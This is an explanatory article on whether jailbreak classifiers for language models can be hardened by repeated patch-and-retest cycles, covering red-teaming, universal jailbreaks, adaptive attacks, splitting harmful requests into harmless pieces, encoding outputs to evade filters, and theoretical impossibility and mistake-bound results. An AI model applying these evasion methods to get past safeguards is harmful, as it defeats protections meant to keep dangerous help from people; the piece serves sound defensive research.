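# Can jailbreak classifiers be hardened by repeated patching? What adversarial learning theory predicts

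## How jailbreak classifiers are built, attacked and repaired

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards. Companies train large language models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon, but users have found ways around that training since the early chatbots. Some companies have therefore added jailbreak classifiers, which check inputs, outputs or whole exchanges and block those they score as harmful. A classifier can be a separate model or a small probe attached to the main one. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the classifiers the company added to its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025.

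Classifiers also fail, and when one does, the company repairs it and attackers start again on the repaired version. Researchers have disagreed since before language models existed about whether this cycle makes a classifier harder to break in the long run.

### Single and universal jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak is a single jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Companies worry about these far more than about a trick that extracts one answer. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that a person with basic scientific training who wanted to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The answers would also have to be reliable, because that person could not tell a wrong answer from a right one.

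Suppose a jailbreak yields a usable answer to six questions in ten, and a project needs ten usable answers. If each question succeeds or fails independently, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a similar but less strict model, in which the other four answers in ten still carry partial information. They estimated that their safeguards could cut an attacker's gain by orders of magnitude on long projects. They call the model illustrative, and that caution is warranted because real attackers retry and combine jailbreaks. Anthropic also concedes that a short conversation might yield a plan that someone could carry out later without the language model.

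Researchers have no agreed meaning for "most requests", so a report that nobody found a universal jailbreak means little without the threshold used. Sharma and colleagues gave their attackers ten questions and looked for a jailbreak that answered all ten with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used eight questions. They counted any attack that answered more than five as a "high-risk vulnerability" and called an attack "universal" only if it answered all eight.

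### What the classifiers read

An input classifier scores the user's message before the model replies. It can stop a request early, but it has to predict from the message alone what the answer will contain. An output classifier scores the answer while the model is writing it. The version that Sharma and colleagues built estimates after every token (a word or a piece of one) how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once an estimate passes a fixed limit.

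Each of these classifiers scores only half of the conversation, and an answer can look innocent until one reads the question it replies to. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the question. It needed about 50% more computing than the pair of classifiers it replaced. To reduce this, they first screened exchanges with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes as it writes. The probe sends suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier for a combined verdict. It can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because it only escalates exchanges and never refuses them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the finished system needs roughly 1% extra computing.

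### The threshold

The system blocks a request when the classifier's score reaches a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests (false positives). Raising it does the reverse. No threshold eliminates both missed attacks and false positives unless the scores perfectly separate attacks from harmless requests.

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) trained a standard spam filter on messages from a linguistics mailing list and ran it with three different penalties for blocking a legitimate message. The filter gained 1 point for every correct decision and lost 1 for every missed spam message. With those payoffs, the best rule is to block a message only when the odds that it is spam exceed (1 + penalty) / 2.

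| Penalty for blocking a legitimate message | Odds of spam needed to block | Spam missed (of 481) | Legitimate messages blocked (of 2,412) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 to 1 | 94 | 2 |
| 100 | 50.5 to 1 | 124 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 500.5 to 1 | 165 | 1 |

Going from the first row to the second lets through one more legitimate message and 30 more spam messages. The next step lets through another 41 spam messages and, in this sample, no more legitimate ones.

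Builders of jailbreak classifiers tend to fix the false-positive side first. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on harmless refusals. Their first prototype, which they had tuned for robustness, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic; a later system added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. (They had also retrained the classifiers in between, so the threshold explains only part of that gap.)

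A company can also deliberately block a band of probably harmless requests, called the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made this margin wider than ever before for Claude Fable 5, whose underlying model is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic calls a jailbreak "minor" if it only gets answers to requests in the margin, because those answers were very likely harmless anyway. A narrow harmful jailbreak elicits one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one elicits a whole class of them. The margin absorbs small errors at the boundary, but legitimate users get more refusals.

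### One turn of the loop

The patch-and-retest loop goes like this: find a jailbreak, change the classifier so that it blocks the jailbreak, attack the new version, repeat.

Companies discover jailbreaks in several ways. They hire or invite people, called red teams, to attack their systems. Bounty programmes pay outsiders for the same work; Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak. Government testers also take part, and according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, sustained work with them uncovers more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation does. Slower and stronger classifiers can be run on past conversations, and contractors watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks on offer. A company can also use batch-level monitoring, which looks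 for suspicious patterns across many interactions or accounts instead of judging each one alone. If all these methods miss a jailbreak, the company learns of it from an incident.

The next step is triage. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale that grades a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack and how easily someone could obtain it. Developers also have to locate the fault. One apparent universal jailbreak in Sharma and colleagues' bounty programme came from a programming error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

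If the classifier is at fault, it needs new training data, and a single example provides little. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed getting good at patching after a handful of observed attacks instead of searching for a perfect fixed defence. They had a language model write 1,000 variants for each attack strategy, retrained an input classifier on the variants and harmless requests, and then reset the threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged. Without that last step, the retrained classifier could stop the new attack simply by blocking more requests of every kind.

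After Peng and colleagues repaired the classifier using a single example of each strategy, the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds fell by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions by a factor of more than 15. Both are large reductions, but the difference shows that the repair worked less well on attacks that differed from the examples. A patch region is a family of related attacks that one repair blocks together, and the attack surface is the set of all attacks that could be tried on the system. The dispute over repeated patching largely depends on how much of the attack surface one patch region covers. The experiment cannot settle this because Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions in advance, whereas a real attacker could study the repaired classifier first.

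Before release, the company runs a regression test, replaying old attacks and ordinary traffic to check that the repair has not allowed earlier attacks to work again or started to block harmless users. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report estimates that adjusting a classifier often takes 1 to 10 days, and that responding to attacks that expose a fundamental weakness can take weeks or months.

Claude Fable 5 is a public example of one full cycle of attack and repair. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and on June 12 the US government imposed export controls, after which Anthropic withdrew the model from all users. Anthropic then trained a new classifier to detect the reported behaviour, and it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation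 (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards, and the model became available again on July 1. The new classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the old one. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, noted while the model was still offline that the seriousness of the jailbreak was contested. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

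Developers can also use this loop to make a classifier block less. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules, produced new training data from them, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests. The system then diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

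### A game against an opponent who reacts

Repairing a jailbreak classifier after each failure resembles ordinary engineering, where learning from failure has an excellent record, except that attackers adapt to the repairs. When engineers stiffen a bridge that swayed too much, the wind does not change, so the repair keeps its value and failures become rarer. People attacking a classifier look for whatever the last repair left open. Software faces such attackers too, but a programmer can often find the faulty line and correct it, and Anthropic remarks that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. A classifier has no faulty line to correct because its boundary is learned from training examples, and retraining shifts that boundary in places its developers did not choose.

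Dalvi and colleagues posed this problem formally in 2004. Spam filters of the time worked well until spammers learned to disguise their messages, and the only remedy was what the paper calls "repeated, manual, ad hoc reconstruction" of the filter. Existing methods for data that drift over time did not allow the drift to depend on the filter. Dalvi and colleagues instead treated filtering as a game between two players, each with gains and losses.

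In the simplest version of the spam-filtering model, the spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through and loses 1 point for each innocent word added as camouflage. He looks for the fewest words that will bring the message under the filter's threshold, and adds them only if there are fewer than 20. This is his best response, meaning the action that serves a player best given what the other player does. A spammer who works this way is an adaptive attacker, one who designs the attack after seeing or probing the defence. Probing requires queries. For a guarded language model, a query is one attempt sent to the system, from which the attacker learns at least whether the system blocked it.

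The filter can use the same reasoning in reverse. Given an innocent-looking message *x′*, it adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages *x* whose best disguise *A(x)* would be exactly *x′*:

P_A(*x′* | spam) = Σ P(*x* | spam), summed over every *x* with *A(x)* = *x′*.

If the sum is large enough, the filter blocks the message. With the penalty set at 10, the standard filter missed all 481 disguised spam messages. The filter that anticipated the disguise missed 93, about as many as the standard filter had missed when the spam was not disguised, and it blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer swapped words for synonyms instead, the standard filter missed 408 messages and the anticipating filter missed 164. These results depend on the generous assumptions that each player knows the other's costs and that the spammer does not expect the filter to anticipate him.

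The researchers then continued the game for more rounds, and the word-adding version never reached a stable state. Words that spammers added became suspicious, so spammers dropped them. The words then looked innocent again, and spammers went back to adding them. The filter's performance swung between two levels but did not collapse, and the anticipating filter beat the standard one in every round.

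In that repeated game, each side responds to the other's last move. In a Stackelberg game, one player instead commits to a strategy first, and the other observes it and responds. For a defender, committing means fixing a defence, or a policy for changing it, in a way the attacker can rely on. Suppose the same spammer will add at most 20 words to disguise a message. The filter's owner could announce a boundary so strict that most spam would need more than 20 added words to cross it. The spammer's best response is then to leave most messages as they are, and the filter catches them. Like a safety margin, the strict boundary also blocks some legitimate mail near it. Games of this form are studied in strategic classification, the theory of classifying people who can change their features, with some effort, to get the label they want.

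There are grounds for both hope and pessimism about repeated patching. CNAS holds that all models are vulnerable in principle, but that developers can harden them considerably in practice. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks safeguards by how much a reliable jailbreak costs. Two of the four models tested withstood the attacks, and each of the other two was jailbroken for under $300.

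The most pessimistic view is that the attacker always wins, because a boundary learned from examples has errors somewhere and a persistent attacker will find another after every repair. Those who think repeated patching can succeed reply that each patch may block a whole family of attacks, and that the families may run out or become too rare to find. Others hold that it is enough to make attacks difficult, since a jailbreak that takes more effort than it is worth to an attacker does little harm.

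## The view that the attacker always wins

The view that repeated patching is futile depends on two claims. The first is that every repaired classifier still has holes, and the second is that attackers will keep finding them with a manageable amount of effort. Most of the theory concerns the first claim. Researchers have argued for it from geometry, cryptography and logic, but the strength of each argument depends on how well its assumptions fit real prompts and classifiers. Pessimists can also point out that attackers have broken most published defences.

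### Errors close to almost every input

The geometric argument grew out of work on how tiny changes to a picture can fool image classifiers. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a toy problem. Each data point lies on one of two nested spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and a neural network has to tell which. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. The researchers then searched for mistakes. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, they found mistakes an average of 0.18 away, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

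Errors can be both this rare and this close because of concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any region that fills a sizable fraction of the space. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved that in any such space, a classifier with a constant error rate has errors near almost all inputs, regardless of its training.

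In the simplest case, the inputs are strings of *n* bits, each bit a fair coin flip. Let μ be the share of strings the classifier gets wrong. For a string *x*, let *d*(*x*) be the number of bits one must change to reach the nearest misclassified string, so *d*(*x*) = 0 exactly when *x* is misclassified. Let *a* be the average of *d* over all strings.

Changing one bit of *x* changes *d*(*x*) by at most 1, so McDiarmid's inequality limits the probability that *d* is far from its average, *a*. The probability that *d* is at least *b* below *a* is at most e^(−2*b*²/*n*), and the same limit applies to the probability that *d* is at least *b* above *a*.

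Now set *b* = *a*. Falling *a* below the average means *d* = 0, which happens with probability μ. So μ ≤ e^(−2*a*²/*n*), which rearranges to

*a* ≤ √(*n* · ln(1/μ) / 2).

That limits the average distance. To cover nearly all strings, choose a small share δ to leave out. By the upper half of the inequality, no more than that share lies further than √(*n* · ln(1/δ) / 2) above the average. So all but a share δ of strings lie within

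√(*n* · ln(1/μ) / 2) + √(*n* · ln(1/δ) / 2)

bit changes of an error. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, reached the same bound by a different route, along with a sharper estimate for long strings. With *n* = 10,000 and δ = 1%, the two formulas give:

| Error rate | 99% of strings lie within (proved bound) | Sharper estimate for long strings |
|---|---|---|
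| 1 in 1,000 | 338 bits | 271 bits |
| 1 in 1 million | 415 bits | 354 bits |
| 1 in 1 billion | 474 bits | 416 bits |

Two random strings of this length differ in about 5,000 bits, so all of these distances are short. Even if patching cut the error rate a thousandfold, the bound would rise only from 338 bits to 415. Raising it to 1,000 bits would require an error rate below one in 10^62.

These errors are also not necessarily hard to find. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) describes algorithms that find them in polynomial time (the work grows like a fixed power of the string's length) as long as the error rate is not negligible. Separate theorems address how many queries an attacker needs when the system reveals only whether it blocked a prompt.

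The bound would not apply to a classifier with no errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network on unlimited data, and it learned a boundary that separated their spheres perfectly. Nobody expects a jailbreak classifier to be perfect, so the argument depends on whether prompts behave like random strings.

These bounds mostly don't carry over to real prompts. Nearly all random strings are gibberish, so "99% of strings" could leave out every prompt that a person would ever write. Diochnos and colleagues warn that bounds of this kind do not cover images, voices or other practical data. The derivation also covers more than coin flips, because it only needs the *n* pieces to be independent, and the pieces could be words instead of bits. But the words of a sentence depend heavily on one another. The bound is also weak for short texts. For 200 independently chosen words and an error rate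 of one in a thousand, it comes to about 48 words, nearly a quarter of the prompt.

How much the data matter is clear from a formula in Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* They treat an image as a point in a cube with sides of length 1. *U* is the peak density of a class of images: it equals 1 if the class spreads evenly over the cube, and it grows as the images crowd together. Provided the classifier assigns the class no more than half of the cube, a random image from the class is either misclassified already or within distance ε of an image with a different label, with probability at least

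1 − *U* · e^(−2πε²) / (2πε).

For *U* = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.97%. For *U* = 10,000, it is below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Even 10,000 is small for *U*. If an image had 3,000 pixel values and each used only half of its range, *U* would be at least 2^3000. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data, more than the number of dimensions, makes classifiers vulnerable, and call the question in their title ill-posed.

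Others have tried to measure the effect on real images. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) reports a large gap between the robustness of the best image classifiers and the limit that concentration imposes. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) estimates that, on a standard set of small photographs, the best possible classifier could err on as few as 6.3% of them under attack, though this doesn't show that any training method could find that classifier. The paper concludes that concentration is not an important factor in the failures of existing classifiers on these images. So geometry seems to explain little of the failure even on images, where the argument started. Text could be different, but these measurements give no reason to expect that.

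The error nearest to a given prompt may be useless to an attacker. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after small changes to its pixels, but 10,000 bits of plain text are only about 1,250 characters, and 338 bit changes could damage more than a quarter of those characters. The result might be a garbled, harmless message that the classifier wrongly blocks, which still counts as an error in the theorem. The proof also works if only harmful requests that get through are counted as errors, but the nearest such request may ask for something the attacker does not want. Jailbreakers are also not limited to small changes, since they can rewrite the whole prompt. They need a text that passes the classifier and still gets a usable answer, and the geometry cannot be used to estimate how common such texts are.

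Jailbreak classifiers could also avoid this problem by answering "don't know", an option Shafahi and colleagues mention for images. The classifier then no longer has to label every point of the space, and the regions it does label can be small. For a jailbreak classifier, "don't know" would mean blocking unfamiliar text, much as a safety margin does. An attacker could still provoke extra refusals, and some unusual but harmless requests would be blocked.

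### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A filter has to use less computing power than the model it guards, or the company might as well run the filter instead. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference in computing power can make the filter fail.

Their main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle can be made quickly but takes a preset amount of time to solve, and extra computers do not help because each step needs the result of the previous one. In the classic version, the solver squares a number, keeps the remainder after division by *N*, and repeats this *t* times. *N* is the product of two large primes, which the puzzle's maker knows and can use to compute the answer quickly. Cryptographers believe that everyone else has to do the *t* squarings in order. A quantum computer would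 break this version, but newer ones are based on a problem called Learning With Errors, which may withstand quantum computers.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Under that assumption, for any source of sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there exist a language model and a source of malicious prompts that make the model produce harmful output. No filter that runs much faster than the model can tell these malicious prompts from the innocent ones, because the filter doesn't have time to solve a puzzle that the model can solve.

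This result threatens patching more than the geometric argument does, because it applies to every filter of the given speed, including any version a company might train later. If a deployed model met the conditions, no amount of retraining would fix a fast prompt filter.

But the theorem only proves that *some* model is like this, and the researchers designed that model to fail. They concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but reply that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite a weakness in Ethereum smart contracts that a thief used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. That is a fair warning, but it hardly shows that any particular contrived flaw will turn up in practice. Still, a model that can run code is more like the constructed one than a plain chatbot is, because it can carry out long calculations on request.

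The theorem also covers only prompts. In its construction, the model gives the harmful answer in plain language, so an output classifier could still catch it. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about outputs. It shows that for every model there is a modified model, and a definition of harm, such that no efficient filter can tell the modified model's harmful outputs from the original's safe ones. This holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model, so in that respect the result is stronger. However, it matters only where harm is hard to recognise. As the researchers point out, an output filter is trivial to build if anyone can easily tell whether an answer is harmful. Their example of a hard case is a business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of client.

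Unlike with that plan, a biologist can tell what a protocol for making a pathogen is for by reading it. Requests about software security are closer to the hard case, because the same description of a flaw helps both someone repairing it and someone exploiting it, and the text may not show which of them is asking.

Two further theorems cover prompt filters of any realistic power, even ones stronger than the model. Both assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, through either a shared secret or a public key that the attacker uses to write prompts. Such a model would be sabotaged or treacherous, which is a different problem from jailbreaking.

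None of this rules out a prompt filter as capable as the model, or one that reads the model's internal workings. Cunningham and colleagues built a linear probe of the second kind, which could detect any work the model does to make sense of a disguised prompt. The probe may still be unreliable, but the theorem does not cover it. Ball and colleagues limit their own conclusion to filters outside the model's architecture and weights.

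### Programs that no filter can judge

A company may want its classifier to block malicious programs written by a language model. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) observe in *LLM Censorship* that Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, rules out doing this perfectly. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it behaves that way, and this applies to the behavior that makes a program malware.

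Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, but it is unproved, so nobody can certify the program as safe. Running it for a million steps without incident does not prove that the next step is safe, although an observer would have proof if it broke the rule. For prohibitions in general, watching a program catches every violation, but no checkable set of rules can certify every safe program.

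Pérez-Acle also proves that any sound rulebook *n* bits long omits some safe program of about the same length. If someone adds a rule for that program, the longer rulebook omits another. This makes the system less useful but not more dangerous, because the gatekeeper is only failing to clear safe programs. According to *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026), however, no finite blacklist blocks every program with a given dangerous behaviour, because there are infinitely many such programs. That counts against repairing a classifier one jailbreak at a time, but the result does not apply to a patch region that covers a whole family of attacks, because such a region is not a finite list.

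Real computers have limited memory and real prompts have limited length, so Rice's theorem does not technically apply to them, as Glukhov and colleagues concede. A checker that only has to judge the first *T* steps of a program can always reach the right verdict, but Pérez-Acle proves that a checker which is never wrong must take nearly *T* steps on at least one program. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, he found that this difficulty arises with adversarial programs rather than typical ones. That is reassuring for ordinary software checking, but much less so for security, where an adversary may have chosen the program.

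These results are much less discouraging than they sound because they concern filters that block everything harmful and nothing else, which no company promises. A filter that may also block harmless programs can be perfectly safe, for example by blocking every program. Pérez-Acle says that gatekeeping is not hopeless, because a gatekeeper can aim for a checkable list that contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, and use its discretion for the cases in between. Many of the questions that worry AI companies most are also about whether a finite piece of text helps someone build a weapon, rather than what a program will eventually do.

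Glukhov and colleagues offer a different proof for finite texts. They assume that a model will put its answer into any reversible code the user asks for. They also assume that the filter sees only the output, and that it must treat a coded harmful text as harmful whenever the user might be able to decode it. Given any forbidden text and any permitted text, some reversible code turns the first into the second. The permitted text could therefore be the forbidden one in code, so the filter must block it too. Since this applies to every permitted text, the filter must block everything or nothing.

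Filters that see only the output are the weak point. An exchange classifier also sees what the user asked for, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result does not cover filters that combine inputs with outputs. They also leave aside filters that read a model's internal state. An attacker normally has to choose a code before knowing what the answer will be, so the coded answer will seldom be fluent, innocent prose. A strict classifier can block text it cannot read, though this would also block some people with legitimate uses for such text.

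### Harmful wholes from harmless parts

In the same paper, Glukhov and colleagues describe an attack that works even if the classifier makes no mistakes. They write a harmful text as *w* = *S*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ), where the pieces *e* are harmless and *S* is the structure that joins them. A user can ask for each piece in a separate conversation and then put *w* together themselves. A filter that judges each conversation alone correctly lets every piece through.

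Patching does not solve this problem because there is no error for the new training data to correct, and a stricter threshold would block requests that really are harmless. This seems the hardest of the theoretical arguments to answer by improving the classifier.

How much it matters in practice depends on what the attacker already knows. In general, the attacker has to know *S* and which pieces to request. For example, someone could request any text one harmless letter at a time, but only if they already knew the text. The novice whom Anthropic worries about would probably struggle to split a weapons project into innocent questions and reassemble the answers. An expert could do it but has less to gain. However, Glukhov and colleagues raise the possibility that the model itself might supply the structure. They recommend access controls and user monitoring, both of which work outside the classifier.

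### No perfect filter, or no progress?

The argument that people most often read as a verdict on guardrails in general comes from Vassilev (2025) at NIST, the US standards institute. Vassilev's paper, *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI systems. Gödel showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. Vassilev's theorem is that for any prompt checker, there is some truth about the prohibited prompts that the checker cannot verify.

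The proof follows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem. A prompt is "complex" if every program that prints it is longer than *n* bits. Infinitely many prohibited prompts are complex, because there are only finitely many short programs. If the checker could verify a proof that a particular prohibited prompt is complex, a program could search all prohibited prompts and all possible proofs until it found that proof, then print the prompt. Writing down *n* takes only about log₂ *n* bits and the rest of the program has a fixed length, so for large *n* the program is far shorter than *n* bits. This contradicts the proof that the prompt is complex, so the checker can never verify such a proof.

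Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but that does not follow. The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt. A filter may correctly judge whether the prompt is harmful without being able to prove anything about program lengths. For example, the proof applies to the checker of a filter that blocks every prompt, yet no prompt evades that filter. The proof also relies on a search program that can go through the prohibited prompts, which requires some way of identifying them.

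The conclusion may well be true of any useful filter, for simpler reasons that Vassilev also gives. Language is ambiguous, and context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) are now too large for anyone to test every prompt that fits.

Even if no fixed set of guardrails stops every attack, it doesn't follow that a sequence of guardrails never makes progress, which is a much stronger claim. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, answer Vassilev with a small example. The possible attacks form an infinite list *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …, and version *t* of a defence blocks the first *t* of them. Every version misses infinitely many attacks, but each particular attack is eventually blocked permanently.

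Vassilev would probably not object. He writes that new rules make the attackers' task harder, because prompts that beat the old policy may fail against the new one. He suggests that defenders follow the patch-and-retest loop, searching for new adversarial prompts and updating the policy to cover them. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) likewise says that guaranteeing safety through technical advances alone is unrealistic, but recommends repeated rounds of attack and repair until a system withstands a wide range of attacks.

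The example still partly supports the pessimist, because some attack works at every moment and an attacker needs only one. Patching is worthwhile if unblocked attacks become rarer or harder to find, but if the next one is always as easy to find as the last, the attacker wins every round no matter how many have been blocked. Incompleteness does not settle which of these is the case. The answer also depends on whether the list of attacks is endless, since Majumdar and Chavan prove that repair can eventually cover a finite attack surface under certain conditions.

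### The record of broken defences

A pessimist can argue from what has happened rather than from theorems. In 2018 Shafahi and colleagues already described a pattern in which new attacks quickly broke most defences for image classifiers. In October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attacks designed against twelve published defences for language models had bypassed them all, most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

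The original near-zero figures may have been accurate. Researchers had typically tested their defences on fixed collections of known attacks, or with generic automated attacks that used little computing power. The attacks in a fixed collection were included because they had worked on earlier models, and nobody had designed them to beat the new defence. A defence can learn to stop all of them and still be vulnerable to someone who studies it.

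In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li measured part of the difference by keeping everything else the same. They had language models attack AI agents in 21 scenarios. The attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time on the first attempt, and 8.3–19.0% of the time when the attacker could see the defender's replies and try again for up to 15 rounds. Some of that rise may come from repetition alone, because 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once about 14% of the time. Either way, a test that stops after one attempt badly understates what a persistent attacker can do. However, the defenders in this benchmark had no memory between rounds, whereas a company that notices 15 suspicious attempts from one account can act on them.

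The record is weaker evidence about repeated patching than it looks. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with large amounts of computing power, and they state that they did not aim to study how hard any particular defence is to break. They also attacked the published version of each defence. Nobody then repaired the defences and attacked them again, so the results don't show whether patching helps. Some of the models on FAR.AI's leaderboard also withstood attack, so not every system has been broken. To find out whether repeated patching works, researchers have to attack each repaired version and record whether it takes more effort to break than the one before.

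## The view that repeated repair can converge

Some theories of learning predict that repeated repair can succeed, and a few give an upper bound on how many attacks can get through first. The oldest concerns a learner who makes predictions, finds out which were wrong and adjusts. Later work estimates how long testers need to find every flaw, or studies what happens when attackers change their behaviour after each retraining. All of these guarantees depend on conditions that a company guarding a language model may not meet.

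### A limit on the number of mistakes

*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) studies a learner that sees examples one at a time, answers yes or no to each, and is then given the correct answer. For a jailbreak classifier, the examples are prompts, and "yes" means the prompt is an attack. An opponent may choose the prompts and their order, but the correct answers must all follow one fixed rule. The learner has a list of candidate rules that includes the correct one, but isn't told which one it is.

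Suppose the list contains a million rules. For each prompt, the learner lets the remaining rules vote and follows the majority. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong, and the learner strikes them off. After *k* mistakes, at most 1,000,000 / 2^*k* rules remain. The correct rule always survives, so

1,000,000 / 2^*k* ≥ 1, which means *k* ≤ log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.93.

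The learner therefore makes at most 19 mistakes, no matter how long the game lasts or how well the opponent plays. Blocked harmless prompts also count as mistakes, so the number of successful attacks may be lower.

Littlestone also described a version of the game that closely resembles the patch-and-retest loop. The learner proposes a complete classifier, and a tester either returns a prompt that the classifier gets wrong or confirms that none exists. With a million candidate rules, 20 proposals are enough, because at most 19 can fail. But no real red team can confirm that no failing prompt exists, so the developer never knows whether the mistakes are over. An opponent can spend years sending prompts that the classifier handles correctly before sending one that it gets wrong.

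A million rules is also very few compared with the number a real classifier could implement. A classifier with a billion 16-bit parameters has up to 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so the halving argument limits it only to 16 billion mistakes. For a linear probe with 10,000 such weights, the limit is 160,000. In both cases, there are also too many possible rules to take a vote among them.

But the number of rules can be a poor predictor of the number of mistakes. Suppose exactly one prompt in a huge collection is an attack, and there is one candidate rule for each prompt it could be. There are then as many rules as prompts, but a learner who allows everything until the first attack succeeds makes only one mistake. The number of mistakes an opponent can force depends on how the rules differ.

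### Simple rules that allow endless mistakes

The exact limit on mistakes is called the Littlestone dimension. It is defined using a tree with a prompt at the top and two branches below it, one for "attack" and one for "harmless". Each branch leads to another prompt with two branches of its own, and so on for *d* levels. The tree qualifies only if, for every path from top to bottom, some candidate rule gives exactly the answers along that path. An opponent with such a tree can declare each of the learner's first *d* predictions wrong, follow the branch for the opposite answer, and still be consistent with some rule at the end. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest qualifying tree. Littlestone proved that the best possible learner makes exactly that many mistakes in the worst case.

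A better-known measure, the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), is central to the theory of learning from random examples. It is the size of the largest set of prompts that the candidate rules can label in every possible way. It is never larger than the Littlestone dimension and can be far smaller.

Thresholds show that the gap between the VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension can be infinite. Suppose every prompt has a danger score between 0 and 1, and the correct rule blocks everything above an unknown cut-off. The VC dimension is 1, because no cut-off blocks the lower-scoring of two prompts while allowing the higher-scoring one. Now suppose an opponent chooses the prompts, starting with a score of 0.5, and always declares the learner's prediction wrong. The cut-off must then be higher if the learner blocked the prompt, or lower if the learner allowed it. The opponent picks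 the next prompt from the middle of the remaining interval and does the same with it. Because a continuous interval can be halved forever, the opponent can force an unlimited number of mistakes, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

If the score is rounded so that only 1,000 cut-offs are possible, the opponent can force at most 9 mistakes. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) gives exact limits for rules with more boundaries. The limit is 18 mistakes if the harmful prompts fill a single band on a 1,000-point scale, and 120 if they fill up to ten separate bands. So an opponent can force more mistakes when harmful and harmless requests are more finely interleaved.

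Like thresholds, neural networks have infinite Littlestone dimension, even with only two hidden neurons and weights no larger than 1, according to *Online Realizable Regression and Applications for ReLU Networks* (2026). The same paper proves that a learner can keep the total squared error of its outputs finite, so the errors eventually become small. This is little help to a classifier that must block or allow, because even a tiny error near the decision threshold can let an attack through.

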